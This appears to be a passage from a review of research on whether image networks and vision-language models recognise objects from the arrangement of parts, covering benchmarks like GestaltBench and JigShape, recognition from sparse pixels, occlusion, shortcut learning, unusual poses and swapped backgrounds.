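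Many vision transformers also contain information about which part of a picture is the object and which is the background, another property that no small region can reveal. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether simple classifiers could read this from the networks' internal responses when only shape could give the answer. In most of the networks, the responses favoured regions surrounded by another region and, less strongly, regions that bulged outwards. The evidence for parallel edges was less clear, because some simple baseline methods did about as well. A network that contains this information may not use it when naming an object.

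### What leads a network to use arrangement

How much a transformer uses the arrangement of parts depends partly on how it encodes position. The standard ViT-B/16 gives each patch a code for its place in the grid. A relative code instead represents the offset between two patches, such as three to the right and two up, which stays the same when the whole animal shifts within the image. A ViT-B/16 trained on labels had a Configural Shape Score of 38.9 per cent with a simple relative code, compared with 23.6 per cent with the standard code. Four versions with rotary codes, which turn the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, scored between 48.6 and 52.8 per cent.

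If the versions were otherwise trained alike, position codes alone can more than double the score. The score of 50 per cent also complicates the statement in *When Models See Wholes* that vision transformers trained on labels fail the test, because it is forty times the chance level, though well below SigLIP's score.

The training task probably matters as well. DINOv2 trains two copies of a network together, a student and a teacher. The student gets a small crop of a picture and has to match the teacher's output for a larger crop. Doshi and colleagues argue that this rewards a network for relating parts to the whole, and that training on captions has a similar effect because captions describe the whole scene, but they consider training a network to fill in missing pixels insufficient on its own.

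This explanation is plausible, but ordinary ImageNet training also pairs small crops with a target for the whole picture (the label), and Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that small crops make networks more biased towards texture. The teacher's output contains much more detail than a single label, which might account for the difference. But the study compared existing networks that also differed in size and training data, so measuring how much the task itself contributes would require training otherwise identical networks on the different tasks.

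Face recognition is a simpler example of a task that makes arrangement useful. Nearly every face has two eyes, a nose and a mouth, so detecting these parts does not identify anyone, but the distances between them help. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that two convolutional networks of quite different designs, both trained on faces, detected changes in the arrangement of the features as well as in the features themselves.

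*Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition in neural networks* (Jang, Sinha and Boix, 2025) also treats the use of arrangement as something a network can acquire. Doshi and colleagues group this work with studies that mostly use artificial pictures or extra training to test whether a design can use spatial relations. The anagrams instead test whether networks come to use these relations without such help.

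Networks with high Configural Shape Scores also tend to do well on other tests. The score correlates at 0.81 with accuracy on noisy pictures and at 0.76 with a measure of how much a network relies on the object instead of the background. Shape bias correlates less strongly with both, at 0.62 and 0.32. A network that uses the arrangement of parts might be more accurate on noisy pictures because noise spoils fine detail first.

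But these correlations do not show that using arrangement causes the other advantages, because large networks trained on huge collections of pictures could become better at everything. The correlations are also less certain than they would be for 86 unrelated networks, since the 86 include eight versions of DINOv2 and ten versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in the strength of their adversarial training.

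### Hidden targets that vision-language models miss

Despite the high scores of SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, vision-language models can be poor at recognising whole objects from scattered parts. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,813 pictures in which the target is hidden, fragmented or transformed. In some, for example, the objects in a landscape also form the letters of a word. The models named the target in 18.7 per cent of cases on average, with the 12 kinds of task weighted equally, compared with 66.4 per cent for people. The same models named the animal in 78.4 per cent of 800 ordinary photographs.

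The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5V-Turbo, Llama 4 Maverick, LLaVA-NeXT-110B and Mistral Large 3. GLM-5V-Turbo had the highest average, at 29.7 per cent. Newer models exist and might do better, although in this group GPT-5.5 averaged 15.6 per cent, lower than the older GPT-5.1 at 22.3 per cent.

| Task | Best model | People |
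|---|---|---|
| Chinese phrase with covered strokes | 78.1% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 62.9% |
| Chinese idiom fused into one character, easier | 1.0% (two Gemini models) | 62.9% |
| Chinese idiom fused into one character, harder | 7.7% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 42.9% |
| Animal drawn with text characters | 47.4% (GPT-4o) | 68.6% |
| Animal in sparse black-and-white contours | 88.2% (GLM-5V-Turbo) | 71.4% |
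| Figure made of coloured dots | 46.6% (GPT-5.1) | 65.7% |
| Phrase split between letters and their shadow | 78.5% (Qwen3.7-Plus) | 77.1% |
| Mirrored text | 78.5% (GLM-5V-Turbo) | 37.1% |
| Abstract portrait of a public figure | 7.9% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 57.1% |
| Word hidden in a scene | 8.4% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 82.9% |
| Phrase hidden in a scene | 17.5% (two models) | 88.6% |
| Animal hidden in a scene | 5.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 80.0% |

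The best model beat the human average on four of the tasks, though only barely on the letters with shadows. The average model did better than people only on sparse contours, where it scored 76.6 per cent. The human figures are rough, because only seven people took part and each figure in the table is based on 35 answers.

The overall average mixes several abilities. Some tasks require reading Chinese, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 transcribed all 107 mirrored English sentences but none of the mirrored Chinese phrases. Low scores on portraits might partly reflect training that discourages models from naming real people. The models' ranking also varied greatly from task to task, which would be surprising if all the tasks depended mainly on a single ability to see an image as a whole.

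Animals drawn with text characters and animals drawn in sparse contours make a better comparison, because both come from the same collection of photographs. The models averaged 14.5 per cent on the text-character pictures and 76.6 per cent on the contours. Pu and colleagues suggest that sparse contours preserve the animal's overall shape and remove distracting texture, whereas text characters show the shape only through how densely they are packed.

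Six models scored higher on the sparse contours than on the ordinary photographs, possibly because the contour pictures that were kept show easier animals. The researchers had discarded more than 60 per cent of the contour pictures, including those that people could not recognise, so the higher scores do not show that removing the texture made the animals easier to recognise.

Hidden words produced some of the clearest failures. In one picture, white ornaments on a park bench under cherry blossom form the word "Faith". GPT-4o read the word, but GLM-5V-Turbo described seven ornate objects resembling chess pieces. The prompt told the models that the scene also formed letters and asked them to view it as if from a distance. They had no tools to shrink or blur the picture, which might have made the word easier to find.

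The way the models answered does not explain the gap. Three of them took the same 60-question test as two of the participants, with the same wording and scoring. The models got between 18 and 30 per cent right, and the people got 67 per cent. In another experiment, the same three models were asked to select every picture in a 3 × 3 grid that contained a given target, so they did not have to come up with a name. They solved most of the grids with sparse contours but none of those with text characters, hidden words or hidden animals, of which people solved 79, 96 and 32 per cent respectively.

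### Why the two results are compatible

Near-human scores on anagrams are compatible with poor scores on GestaltBench because the two studies tested different kinds of system. Doshi and colleagues tested image networks whose output led directly to a choice among nine animals. In a vision-language model, a language model has to turn the image vectors into a sentence, and information about a faint second interpretation may be lost in that step. In Gavrikov and colleagues' experiments, for example, the language model usually put nearly all of the probability on one answer, even when the image contained evidence for two.

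Anagrams and hidden words also require different things of a network. An anagram shows one animal on a plain background, and its tiles can contain recognisable pieces of ears and legs. A network has to combine these pieces, but nothing else in the picture suggests a different label. In a hidden word, each piece is a complete object, such as an ornament or a leaf, whose identity has nothing to do with the word. A model has to group unlike objects by position alone and ignore a scene that it can describe well. The high scores on sparse contours fit this explanation, because those pictures have an unfamiliar surface but contain no other scene to recognise.

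### Jigsaw puzzles

Jigsaw puzzles test arrangement more directly, because a model has to work out where each piece belongs. In *JigShape*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models a photograph cut into 16 numbered pieces, with tabs and hollows like those of a real jigsaw, and asked for the row and column of each piece. GPT-5.5 placed 69.7 per cent of the pieces correctly, compared with 6.3 per cent expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.2 without reasoning placed between 6.6 and 8.5 per cent, and Grok 4.2 with reasoning placed 12 per cent.

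GPT-5.5 apparently relied more on the outlines of the pieces than on the photograph. When the pieces had straight edges, it placed only 23.9 per cent correctly. Part of this drop occurs because straight cuts make some puzzles ambiguous, since two pieces of plain sky can be interchangeable. With 64 interlocking pieces, its accuracy was 4.4 per cent, not far above the chance level of 1.6 per cent.

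Models can be trained to score highly while making little use of the picture. Li and colleagues trained two smaller models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma3-12B, on 6,500 interlocking puzzles of various sizes. Both then placed over 97 per cent of the pieces correctly in 16-piece puzzles, but only 10 and 14 per cent when the pieces had straight edges. On 144-piece puzzles, Gemma3-12B placed 40 per cent of the corners correctly and under 2 per cent of the interior pieces. The pieces are never rotated, so a corner's two flat sides show exactly where it belongs without the photograph. The models had learned a shortcut that works on the training puzzles but fails when conditions change.

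Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Jigsaw Interaction Learning for Enhancing Visual Perception and Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on straight-edged puzzles, which remove this shortcut. The model could write short programs to swap two pieces, look at the result, or enlarge part of it. It first learned from 1,600 example solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was then trained on 15,600 pictures cut into four pieces, with a reward for correct solutions and a penalty for using too many steps.

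Before training, the model solved 9.5 per cent of the four-piece puzzles, and afterwards it solved 82.8 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 46.4 per cent and GPT-4o 41.1, while random guessing would solve about 4 per cent. The trained model also improved on nine-piece puzzles, which it had not practised, from 0.4 to 20.8 per cent. It could therefore use the content of the pieces to arrange them, at least when there were few pieces and it could check its work.

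The training also raised the model's average score on nine other vision tests by 3.1 percentage points, from 62.1 to 65.2. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to a better grasp of visual relations. However, three of the four largest gains, between 4.2 and 5.2 points, were on tests that require finding small details in large pictures. The model had practised enlarging parts of a picture and comparing the edges of pieces, so it may have become better at examining details as much as at relating parts to a whole.

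## Recognition from fragments and partly hidden objects

A network that relies on local features should recognise an object with part of it missing, as long as a few distinctive features remain visible. In some experiments, networks exceed this expectation and identify pictures from scattered pixels in which people recognise almost nothing. In others, they fail on objects that people can name easily. Much of the difference comes from how the experimenters chose the visible parts and what they put over the rest.

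### Correct labels from 5 per cent of the pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a network confident in its answer. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as bird, ship and aeroplane.

Suppose a network sees a picture of a ship and gives the label "ship" a probability of 99.9 per cent. A search program covers one pixel with the average colour of the collection, notes the new probability, uncovers the pixel and tries the next. After trying all 1,024 pixels, it covers the one that made the least difference and leaves it covered. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until it has covered the whole picture. Then it uncovers pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one covered, until the probability is back above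 99 per cent. Carter and colleagues call the visible pixels a sufficient input subset.

This takes about half a million runs of the network for one small picture, and would take about four billion for an ImageNet photograph. The researchers therefore used the network's gradient for ImageNet photographs to estimate which pixels mattered least, and covered them 100 at a time.

Three convolutional networks needed an average of 2.2 to 2.5 per cent of a CIFAR-10 picture, or 22 to 26 pixels, to stay 99 per cent confident. To compare the networks with people, Carter and colleagues kept a fixed share of the pixels, choosing those the search had covered last.

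| Visible pixels | Networks correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93–95% | About 94% (earlier estimate) |
| 50%, chosen by the search | Not reported | 68% |
| 30%, chosen by the search | Not reported | 40% |
| 5%, chosen by the search | 92–95% | 19% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 10% | Not tested |

Only four people took part, viewing 100 pictures that the networks had classified confidently. Their accuracy was 19 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, which suggests that the remaining pixels helped a little, perhaps by showing patches of blue sky or sea. The networks were on average 1 to 4 percentage points more confident with 5 per cent of the pixels than with the whole picture, much as one tile in the earlier four-tile example was stronger evidence for "cat" than all four together.

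On ImageNet, the convolutional network Inception v3 needed about 9 per cent of the pixels to stay 90 per cent confident. Many of these pixels were outside the object. For a pizza they traced the edge of the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. The share of pixels needed ranged from 1 per cent for a bearskin hat to 40 per cent for an English foxhound.

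### Whether the pixels contain a real signal

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network confidently assigns a class based on parts of a picture that mean nothing to people. They argue that the datasets are largely at fault, because those parts contain patterns that do predict the label.

Other networks, however, usually misclassify pictures reduced to the chosen pixels. One ResNet-18 classified 94.8 per cent of the test pictures correctly from its own 5 per cent subsets. A second ResNet-18, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, scored 25.8 per cent on those subsets, and the other two designs scored 27.5 and 29.2 per cent. These three scores are closer to the people's 19 per cent than to the first network's score. The search tests hundreds of thousands of partly covered versions of each picture and keeps the ones that work best for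 a single network, so it probably picks up many of that network's peculiarities.

The main evidence that the chosen pixels carry a real signal comes from retraining. Carter and colleagues also ran the search on the training pictures, trained new networks on only the chosen pixels, and tested them on the chosen pixels of new pictures. These networks scored 92 to 95 per cent, about as well as networks trained on whole pictures.

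But the positions of the visible pixels could give away the answer, whatever their colours. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a task in which an object is on either the left or the right of a picture. If a program covers the object, a new network can solve the task by checking which side is covered. When the covered pixels all have the same recognisable colour, the information about the class splits into two parts:

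I(masked picture; class) = I(pixel values; class | mask) + I(mask; class)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The first term on the right is the information the visible pixels add once you know which pixels are covered, and the second is the information in the mask itself. Rong and colleagues measured how large the second term can be by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for whole pictures.

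Their masks came from methods for explaining a network's decisions, not from Carter's search, but Carter's results suggest a similar problem. The table shows how well new networks did when trained and tested on pixels that another network had selected.

| Pixels selected by | New ResNet-20 | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (92.5% on its own selection) | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
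| ResNet-18 (94.8%) | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG-16 (93.3%) | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| No selection, whole pictures | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |

The scores depend more on which network selected the pixels than on which network learned from them. ResNet-20 did better with the 5 per cent of pixels that ResNet-18 selected than with whole pictures. This is probably because the search preserves whatever label the selecting network gave, right or wrong, so the choice of pixels encodes that label and a new network can learn to decode it. If so, the near-perfect retraining results are weak evidence of what the original photographs contain.

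Pixels chosen at random avoid this problem, because their positions cannot depend on the class. Networks trained and tested on a random 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 pixels scored 50 to 54 per cent. On ImageNet, Inception v3 scored 64.5 per cent with a random 10 per cent of pixels, compared with 71.4 per cent for selected pixels and 77.2 per cent for whole photographs. Random pixels did better than selected pixels, at 85.4 against 83.7 per cent, when the right label only had to be in the top five.

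A tenth of a photograph's pixels contains plenty of real signal, but people may also be able to use it. A random tenth of Inception v3's input is almost 9,000 pixels, about as many as in a complete picture 95 pixels on a side. Carter and colleagues did not test people on pixel subsets of ImageNet images.

Some of their results do point to a weakness in the networks. Pictures that a network misclassified had smaller sufficient subsets than pictures it got right, even though the network was less confident about them. Averaging the outputs of several networks made the subsets larger, as did removing a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing. Removing pixels also raised ResNet-20's accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged pictures from 69.4 to 75.5 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones by 1.5 points. Requiring more evidence for an answer seems to make a network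 more reliable, at least on damaged pictures.

### The smallest crops that people recognise

People also fail to recognise an object when the fragment is too small. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, measured this limit with thousands of online participants (Weizmann USA, *Advancing Technology*). If at least half recognised the object in an image, the researchers tested slightly smaller crops and versions with slightly lower resolution, then repeated the process with each version that people still recognised. A minimal image is a crop that at least half of participants recognise but whose reduced versions all fall below that threshold. Some are only about 10 pixels on a side.

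Recognition drops abruptly when a minimal image is reduced. The recognition gap measures this drop. If 90 per cent of people recognise a minimal image and 20 per cent recognise a reduced version, the gap is 0.7. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives Ullman's average gap as 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer models of the time. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people are sensitive to the precise configuration of features in a way that the models were not.

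A small gap between crops is weak evidence that a network declines gradually if it was already failing on the larger crop, because its score has little room to fall. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) note in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* that networks could not recognise people's minimal images, the smallest crops that people can still recognise, even after training on them. That failure doesn't show that networks decline gradually on fragments they can recognise.

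Funke and colleagues therefore repeated the search using a network, BagNet-33 (the version of BagNet with 33-pixel regions), to make the choices. Starting from a whole picture, their program tried smaller crops and lower resolutions, kept the version with the highest probability for the right label, and stopped when every further reduction brought that probability below 50 per cent. On Ullman's original pictures, the average gap was 0.99. For a picture of glasses, the probability dropped from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single step.

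Ullman's gap is a difference in the share of people who recognize an image, while Funke's is a difference in one network's probability. People's limits differ, so the share can fall gradually even if each person's recognition stops suddenly. The network's probability is often close to 0 or 1, so its larger gap does not show that it is more sensitive than people. BagNet-33 shows a sharp drop even though it is not sensitive to the arrangement of a whole object, so such a drop evidently does not require that sensitivity.

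### Crops that fail after losing a row of pixels

In networks, the drop can also happen in large crops. Srivastava and colleagues tested VGG-16, Inception and a ResNet on every square crop of a given size from 500 ImageNet photographs. They called a crop fragile if moving it by one pixel, or making it two pixels narrower and shorter, changed the network's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was in the network's top five.

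The ResNet was the most affected. Among crops one fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side, almost 8 per cent were fragile to at least one way of shrinking them, and about 0.4 per cent were fragile to every way. Among crops four fifths as wide, almost 2 per cent were still fragile to at least one. Shrinking a crop changed a wrong answer to a right one about as often as it did the reverse.

When moving a crop slightly changes a network's label, the pixels gained on one side and lost on the other seem to matter more than the object's new position. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by giving a small network trained on CIFAR-10 a pooling step that took the strongest response from anywhere in the picture. When they moved a 12-pixel picture around on a black background, the pooling step reduced the share of one-pixel moves that changed the label from 75 to 10 per cent. When they moved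 the edges of a 12-pixel crop instead, about 65 per cent of the crops still changed label, some 10 points fewer than without the pooling step.

Such changes have little effect on human recognition. Srivastava and colleagues showed 40 fragile crops to one group of 20 people and slightly smaller versions to another, and asked them to choose from ten broad categories. The groups' success rates differed by 14.5 per cent on average, while the networks' confidence in the right label differed by 56 per cent. The human figure may overstate the effect, because if it is an average of absolute differences, chance alone would produce around 10 points between groups of this size.

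On six of Ullman's pictures, the networks had an average of 13.4 fragile crops that corresponded to minimal images, and people had 5.3. The counts are not quite comparable, because the researchers tested every crop on the networks but, in the human experiment, searched only within crops that people had recognised. The locations may be more informative. People's minimal images were centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head or wing, and the networks' fragile crops overlapped with them by less than 6 per cent.

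All these networks date from 2019 or earlier, and their exact rates are a poor guide to current models because training methods affect the results. Adding small crops to the training pictures, or using standard methods to prevent overfitting, reduced the share of fragile crops in the CIFAR-10 network, in some cases by 12 percentage points or more.

### Photographs with missing tiles

Vision transformers recognize images with missing pieces much better than the convolutional networks before them. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs into 196 tiles, each 16 pixels wide, and blacked out a random selection of the tiles. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with DeiT, a family of vision transformers trained on ImageNet labels.

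With half of the tiles blacked out, DeiT-S correctly identified 70 per cent of the photographs. ResNet-50, which is about the same size, identified 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing. The larger DeiT-B scored about 60 per cent with 80 per cent of the tiles missing, and 37 per cent with 90 per cent missing.

Naseer and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, which lets a transformer give black patches little weight and draw on the visible ones. Their plots of the attention weights in DeiT-B show the later layers concentrating on the visible parts of the picture. A convolutional filter treats the border between a black patch and a visible one like any other part of the picture, so it may respond to an edge that is not part of the object.

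The tiles also happened to suit the transformers because they matched the patches into which DeiT divides its input, so each patch was either intact or completely black. Shifting the tiles to cut across the patches left the overall pattern much the same, although ViT-L, a large transformer, did noticeably worse. Blacking out single pixels also gave a similar pattern, with lower scores. The transformers' advantage shrank considerably with a 4 × 4 grid, whose tiles are large enough to hide most of an object at once.

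In another test, Naseer and colleagues shrank each photograph to 128 pixels and placed it, with nothing hidden, in a corner of a black picture 224 pixels wide. DeiT-S was right for 62.9 per cent of these pictures and ResNet-50 for 5.4 per cent. The smaller object and the large black area were enough to make ResNet-50 misclassify most of the pictures, so its score of 0.1 per cent on half-hidden photographs does not mean that the visible half was useless to it.

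Carter's results with random pixels suggest that training is a large part of the explanation. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.3 per cent on photographs with 90 per cent of their pixels covered at random, but the same design scored 55.7 per cent after training on such pictures. A convolutional network can evidently learn to use scattered fragments. DeiT's training had included many kinds of altered pictures, which may have prepared it for missing tiles. A fair test of attention itself would require training both designs in the same way.

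Different training can also improve a transformer without changing its design. *TransMix* (2021) describes a training method that combines two photographs, as CutMix does, but sets the proportions of their labels according to the network's attention. DeiT-S trained this way did better at every level of tile removal, especially with more than 70 per cent of the tiles missing.

### Shuffled tiles and position codes

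Naseer and colleagues also tested whether transformers rely on position codes to work out how the visible tiles fit together when others are missing. If they do, shuffling the tiles should greatly reduce their accuracy. However, the DeiT models kept more of their accuracy on shuffled photographs than the convolutional networks did. A transformer trained without position codes still classified photographs reasonably well and was even less affected by shuffling. The researchers concluded that position codes contribute little to transformers' ability to cope with missing tiles.

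Accuracy fell as the tiles got smaller, but rose again when the shuffled tiles were exactly the size of the transformer's patches, because the cuts then ran between patches and left each one intact. Part of the accuracy loss on other grids therefore comes from cutting through patches rather than from losing the arrangement of the object. This resembles the effect of false edges in Burgert's experiments.

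The scores depend on training here too. Averaged over the grids, ordinary DeiT-S correctly classified 58.4 per cent of photographs and the version trained with *TransMix* 62.8 per cent. DeiT models trained on repainted photographs lost the advantage, and shuffling harmed them about as much as it harmed a ResNet trained the same way.

These results are consistent with the low Configural Shape Scores of most transformers trained on labels, but they may not apply to transformers trained on captions or on images alone.

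### Objects hidden by other objects

A sofa in front of a car hides part of the car, as a black tile would, but it also adds evidence for a different object. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, tested this kind of occlusion with 500 photographs of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes. They pasted two to four animals, pieces of furniture or other objects over each vehicle. In 77 per cent of the pictures, the pasted objects hid between 60 and 80 per cent of the vehicle.

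The networks had learned to classify ImageNet objects before the experimenters trained them further on about 4,000 images of unobstructed vehicles. The table also includes a model that Zhu and colleagues designed to recognise a vehicle from its visible parts.

| | Nothing in front | Other objects in front |
|---|---|---|
| People | Not tested | 93.3% |
| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% |
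| VGG-16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| Parts model | 92.9% | 67.0% |
| Parts model without positions | 89.9% | 58.9% |

The human score overstates how well people did. The 25 participants could type any name, and the researchers excluded 5,359 of the 25,000 answers because they fitted none of the five categories or more than one. Counting those answers as wrong would lower the human score to about 73 per cent. Participants also had unlimited time and a red box around the vehicle, and the networks had neither. On the other hand, the networks chose from only five categories, so they would have scored about 20 per cent by guessing, while the participants did not know that the answer was always one of five vehicles. People probably did better than the networks, but by less than the gap shown in the table.

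The parts model first detects parts such as wheels, pedals and licence plates from smaller features in suitable positions around them. Each detected part then counts as evidence for the vehicles it belongs to, with a strength that depends on where it is in the picture. For example, a licence plate near the bottom is strong evidence for a bus. If a part is hidden, it adds no evidence for any vehicle.

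When Zhu and colleagues removed the positions from the second stage and kept only the list of parts, accuracy fell by 3 points on unobstructed vehicles and by 8 points on obstructed ones. The arrangement of parts seems to help more when less of the object is visible. But the model had also learned from labels for 113 kinds of part, which the ordinary networks did not have, so arrangement alone doesn't explain why it was more accurate than they were.

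Zhu and colleagues also added a Hopfield network to AlexNet, a method that had already helped with plain masks. The Hopfield network stores AlexNet's responses to complete objects and is meant to restore an incomplete response to the nearest stored one. It raised accuracy from 40.9 to 46.8 per cent when plain masks covered more than 70 per cent of the object, but lowered it from 48.6 to 46.0 per cent when real objects were in front. A mask mostly removes some of AlexNet's responses, whereas a cat in front of a car also adds responses to fur, which may cause the Hopfield network to restore the wrong pattern.

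This is a plausible explanation of why success with masks may not carry over to real objects, but the experiment does not establish it. The memory also reduced accuracy on unobstructed vehicles, from 85.4 to 77.7 per cent, so it may have been too small for this set of photographs. Naseer and colleagues tested only black tiles and pixels, so it is unclear how much of the transformers' advantage would remain with furniture or animals in front of the object.

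### Recent tests of occlusion

*Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) offers some evidence that training on images with artificial gaps helps a model handle real obstructions, up to a point. The paper's model estimates which way an object is facing. Its training images contained few natural obstructions, so the researchers covered random patches of them. They then tested the model on photographs with other objects pasted in front.

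The model did better than its competitors when 20 to 40 per cent of the object was hidden, and came within half a point of the best at 40 to 60 per cent. It fell behind at 60 to 80 per cent, the range that covers most of Zhu's pictures. The models differed in training data and input size, which may have contributed to these results. The researchers credit part of the success at moderate levels to a later step that discards inconsistent estimates from the covered area.

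Heavy obstruction is still a problem for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) reports that most existing models succeeded much less often when the object they had to pick up was heavily rather than lightly hidden. Several failed almost completely when the place to put it was out of view. A method that generates an imagined view from another angle did better. However, a robot that recognises the object correctly can still fail because it does not know where to reach.

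*Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced O-Bench, which tests models that answer questions about pictures on 1,365 images where objects plausibly hide parts of one another. Some of these models seem to have less trouble with covered strokes in writing, since Gemini 3.5 Flash read partly covered Chinese phrases better than people did in GestaltBench. Characters come from a fixed set and fit into familiar phrases, though, so a model can guess a missing stroke from the rest of the phrase. It is much harder to guess the hidden part of a vehicle behind a sofa from the rest of the picture.

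## Unfamiliar poses, backgrounds and styles

Image recognition networks can misname an object in full view if it is upside down, in an unusual place, or drawn instead of photographed. Such pictures occur without anyone trying to cause a mistake, and the errors can reveal which features a network relies on.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, attribute many of these errors to shortcuts, which are decision rules that work on the training data and ordinary tests but fail when conditions change. Their simplest example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so the network could get every answer right by using shape, the number of white pixels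 or position. Testing it on more pictures of the same kind could not show which rule it had learned. When the experimenters broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned to use position.

The same thing can happen with photographs. When several cues predict the label in the training data, the network learns to rely on some of them, often the easiest to extract. Accuracy then falls in a new setting where those cues no longer predict the label. Cows usually stand on grass, for example, so a network can learn to use grass as evidence for "cow" and then miss a cow on a beach. One network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. It did much worse on scans from other hospitals.

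A larger collection of photographs doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut, because most of the additional cows will also be on grass. Animals use shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they seemed to be using subtle differences in colour.

Errors in new settings can also have causes other than shortcuts. A network might fail to recognise a bus from below because its training photographs never showed one from that angle. To demonstrate a shortcut, an experimenter has to identify a cue that predicted the label in training and show that changing only this cue changes the network's answers.

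### Objects turned in space

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested unfamiliar angles with computer-generated pictures of 30 objects, including 20 vehicles and street objects such as traffic lights. They used the best 30 of about 100 three-dimensional models they had bought. Inception-v3 correctly named 83 per cent of the pictures that showed the objects from common viewpoints on a plain background. When they rotated each object at random and varied its place and distance within the frame at random, the network was right 3.09 per cent of the time for the median object.

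That figure overstates the effect of rotation, because the objects' position and distance also varied. Most of the correct answers were for objects close to the camera, and some of the distant objects may have been too small for anyone to recognise.

In a second experiment, Alcorn and colleagues separated these effects by starting from poses that the network had recognised and changing one property at a time to a random value. Tilting the object forwards or backwards caused an error in 83 per cent of cases, turning it about its vertical axis in 69 per cent, and changing only its distance in 81 per cent. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees, depending on the axis.

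The network was far more accurate with balls, which look much the same from every side. This suggests that the errors come from the unfamiliar view rather than the artificial look of the pictures. Alcorn and colleagues think people tend to photograph objects from a few preferred angles, so ImageNet contains few examples from other angles.

Adding the missing angles to the training data helped only with the objects used in training. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet and on difficult poses of the 30 objects misclassified 6.7 per cent of random poses of those objects, down from 99.67 per cent. On seven other objects, its error rate was still 89.2 per cent. The training included only one object per class, which is probably too few for a network to learn how, for example, buses in general look from below.

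Other networks also misclassified nearly all the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence, and AlexNet misclassified 99.9 per cent of them. But an ordinary AlexNet misclassified almost every random pose too, so its errors here do not show that it shares a particular weakness with Inception-v3.

### Animals in new places

Moving an object to a new place changes its surroundings and usually the lighting. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the effect on recognition using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed in the wild and triggered by heat or motion. Each camera's background hardly changes between pictures, so a network can easily learn it.

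The researchers used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained an Inception-v3 network to recognise 15 kinds of animal in pictures from ten of the locations, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at the same ten and on pictures from nine of the other locations. The error rate was 19.06 per cent at the familiar locations and 41.04 per cent at the new ones. The mix of animals was similar overall, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

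Cropping the pictures to the animals removed much of the scenery and lowered the error rates to 8.14 per cent at familiar locations and 19.56 per cent at new ones, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. The crops kept some background, and the pictures still differed in lighting, camera type and viewing angle, so the experiment shows that the network depended on local conditions, but not which ones. Researchers still use these pictures. *WildIng* (2026), for example, tests a wildlife recogniser on them and on photographs from the Serengeti.

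### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them into other scenes. They grouped the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. In one set of pictures, each object's new background came from another photograph of the same class, and in a second set it came from a photograph of a random class. Both sets had the same flaws from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a misleading background matters. For networks trained on ImageNet, the difference was between 6 and 14 percentage points.

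The pasting itself had a larger effect. These networks were 11 to 21 points less accurate with a new background from the same class than with the original photograph. Rough edges probably account for some of this loss. The change of scene may also contribute, since a dog moved from a sofa to a beach is in a different setting even if the beach comes from another dog photograph.

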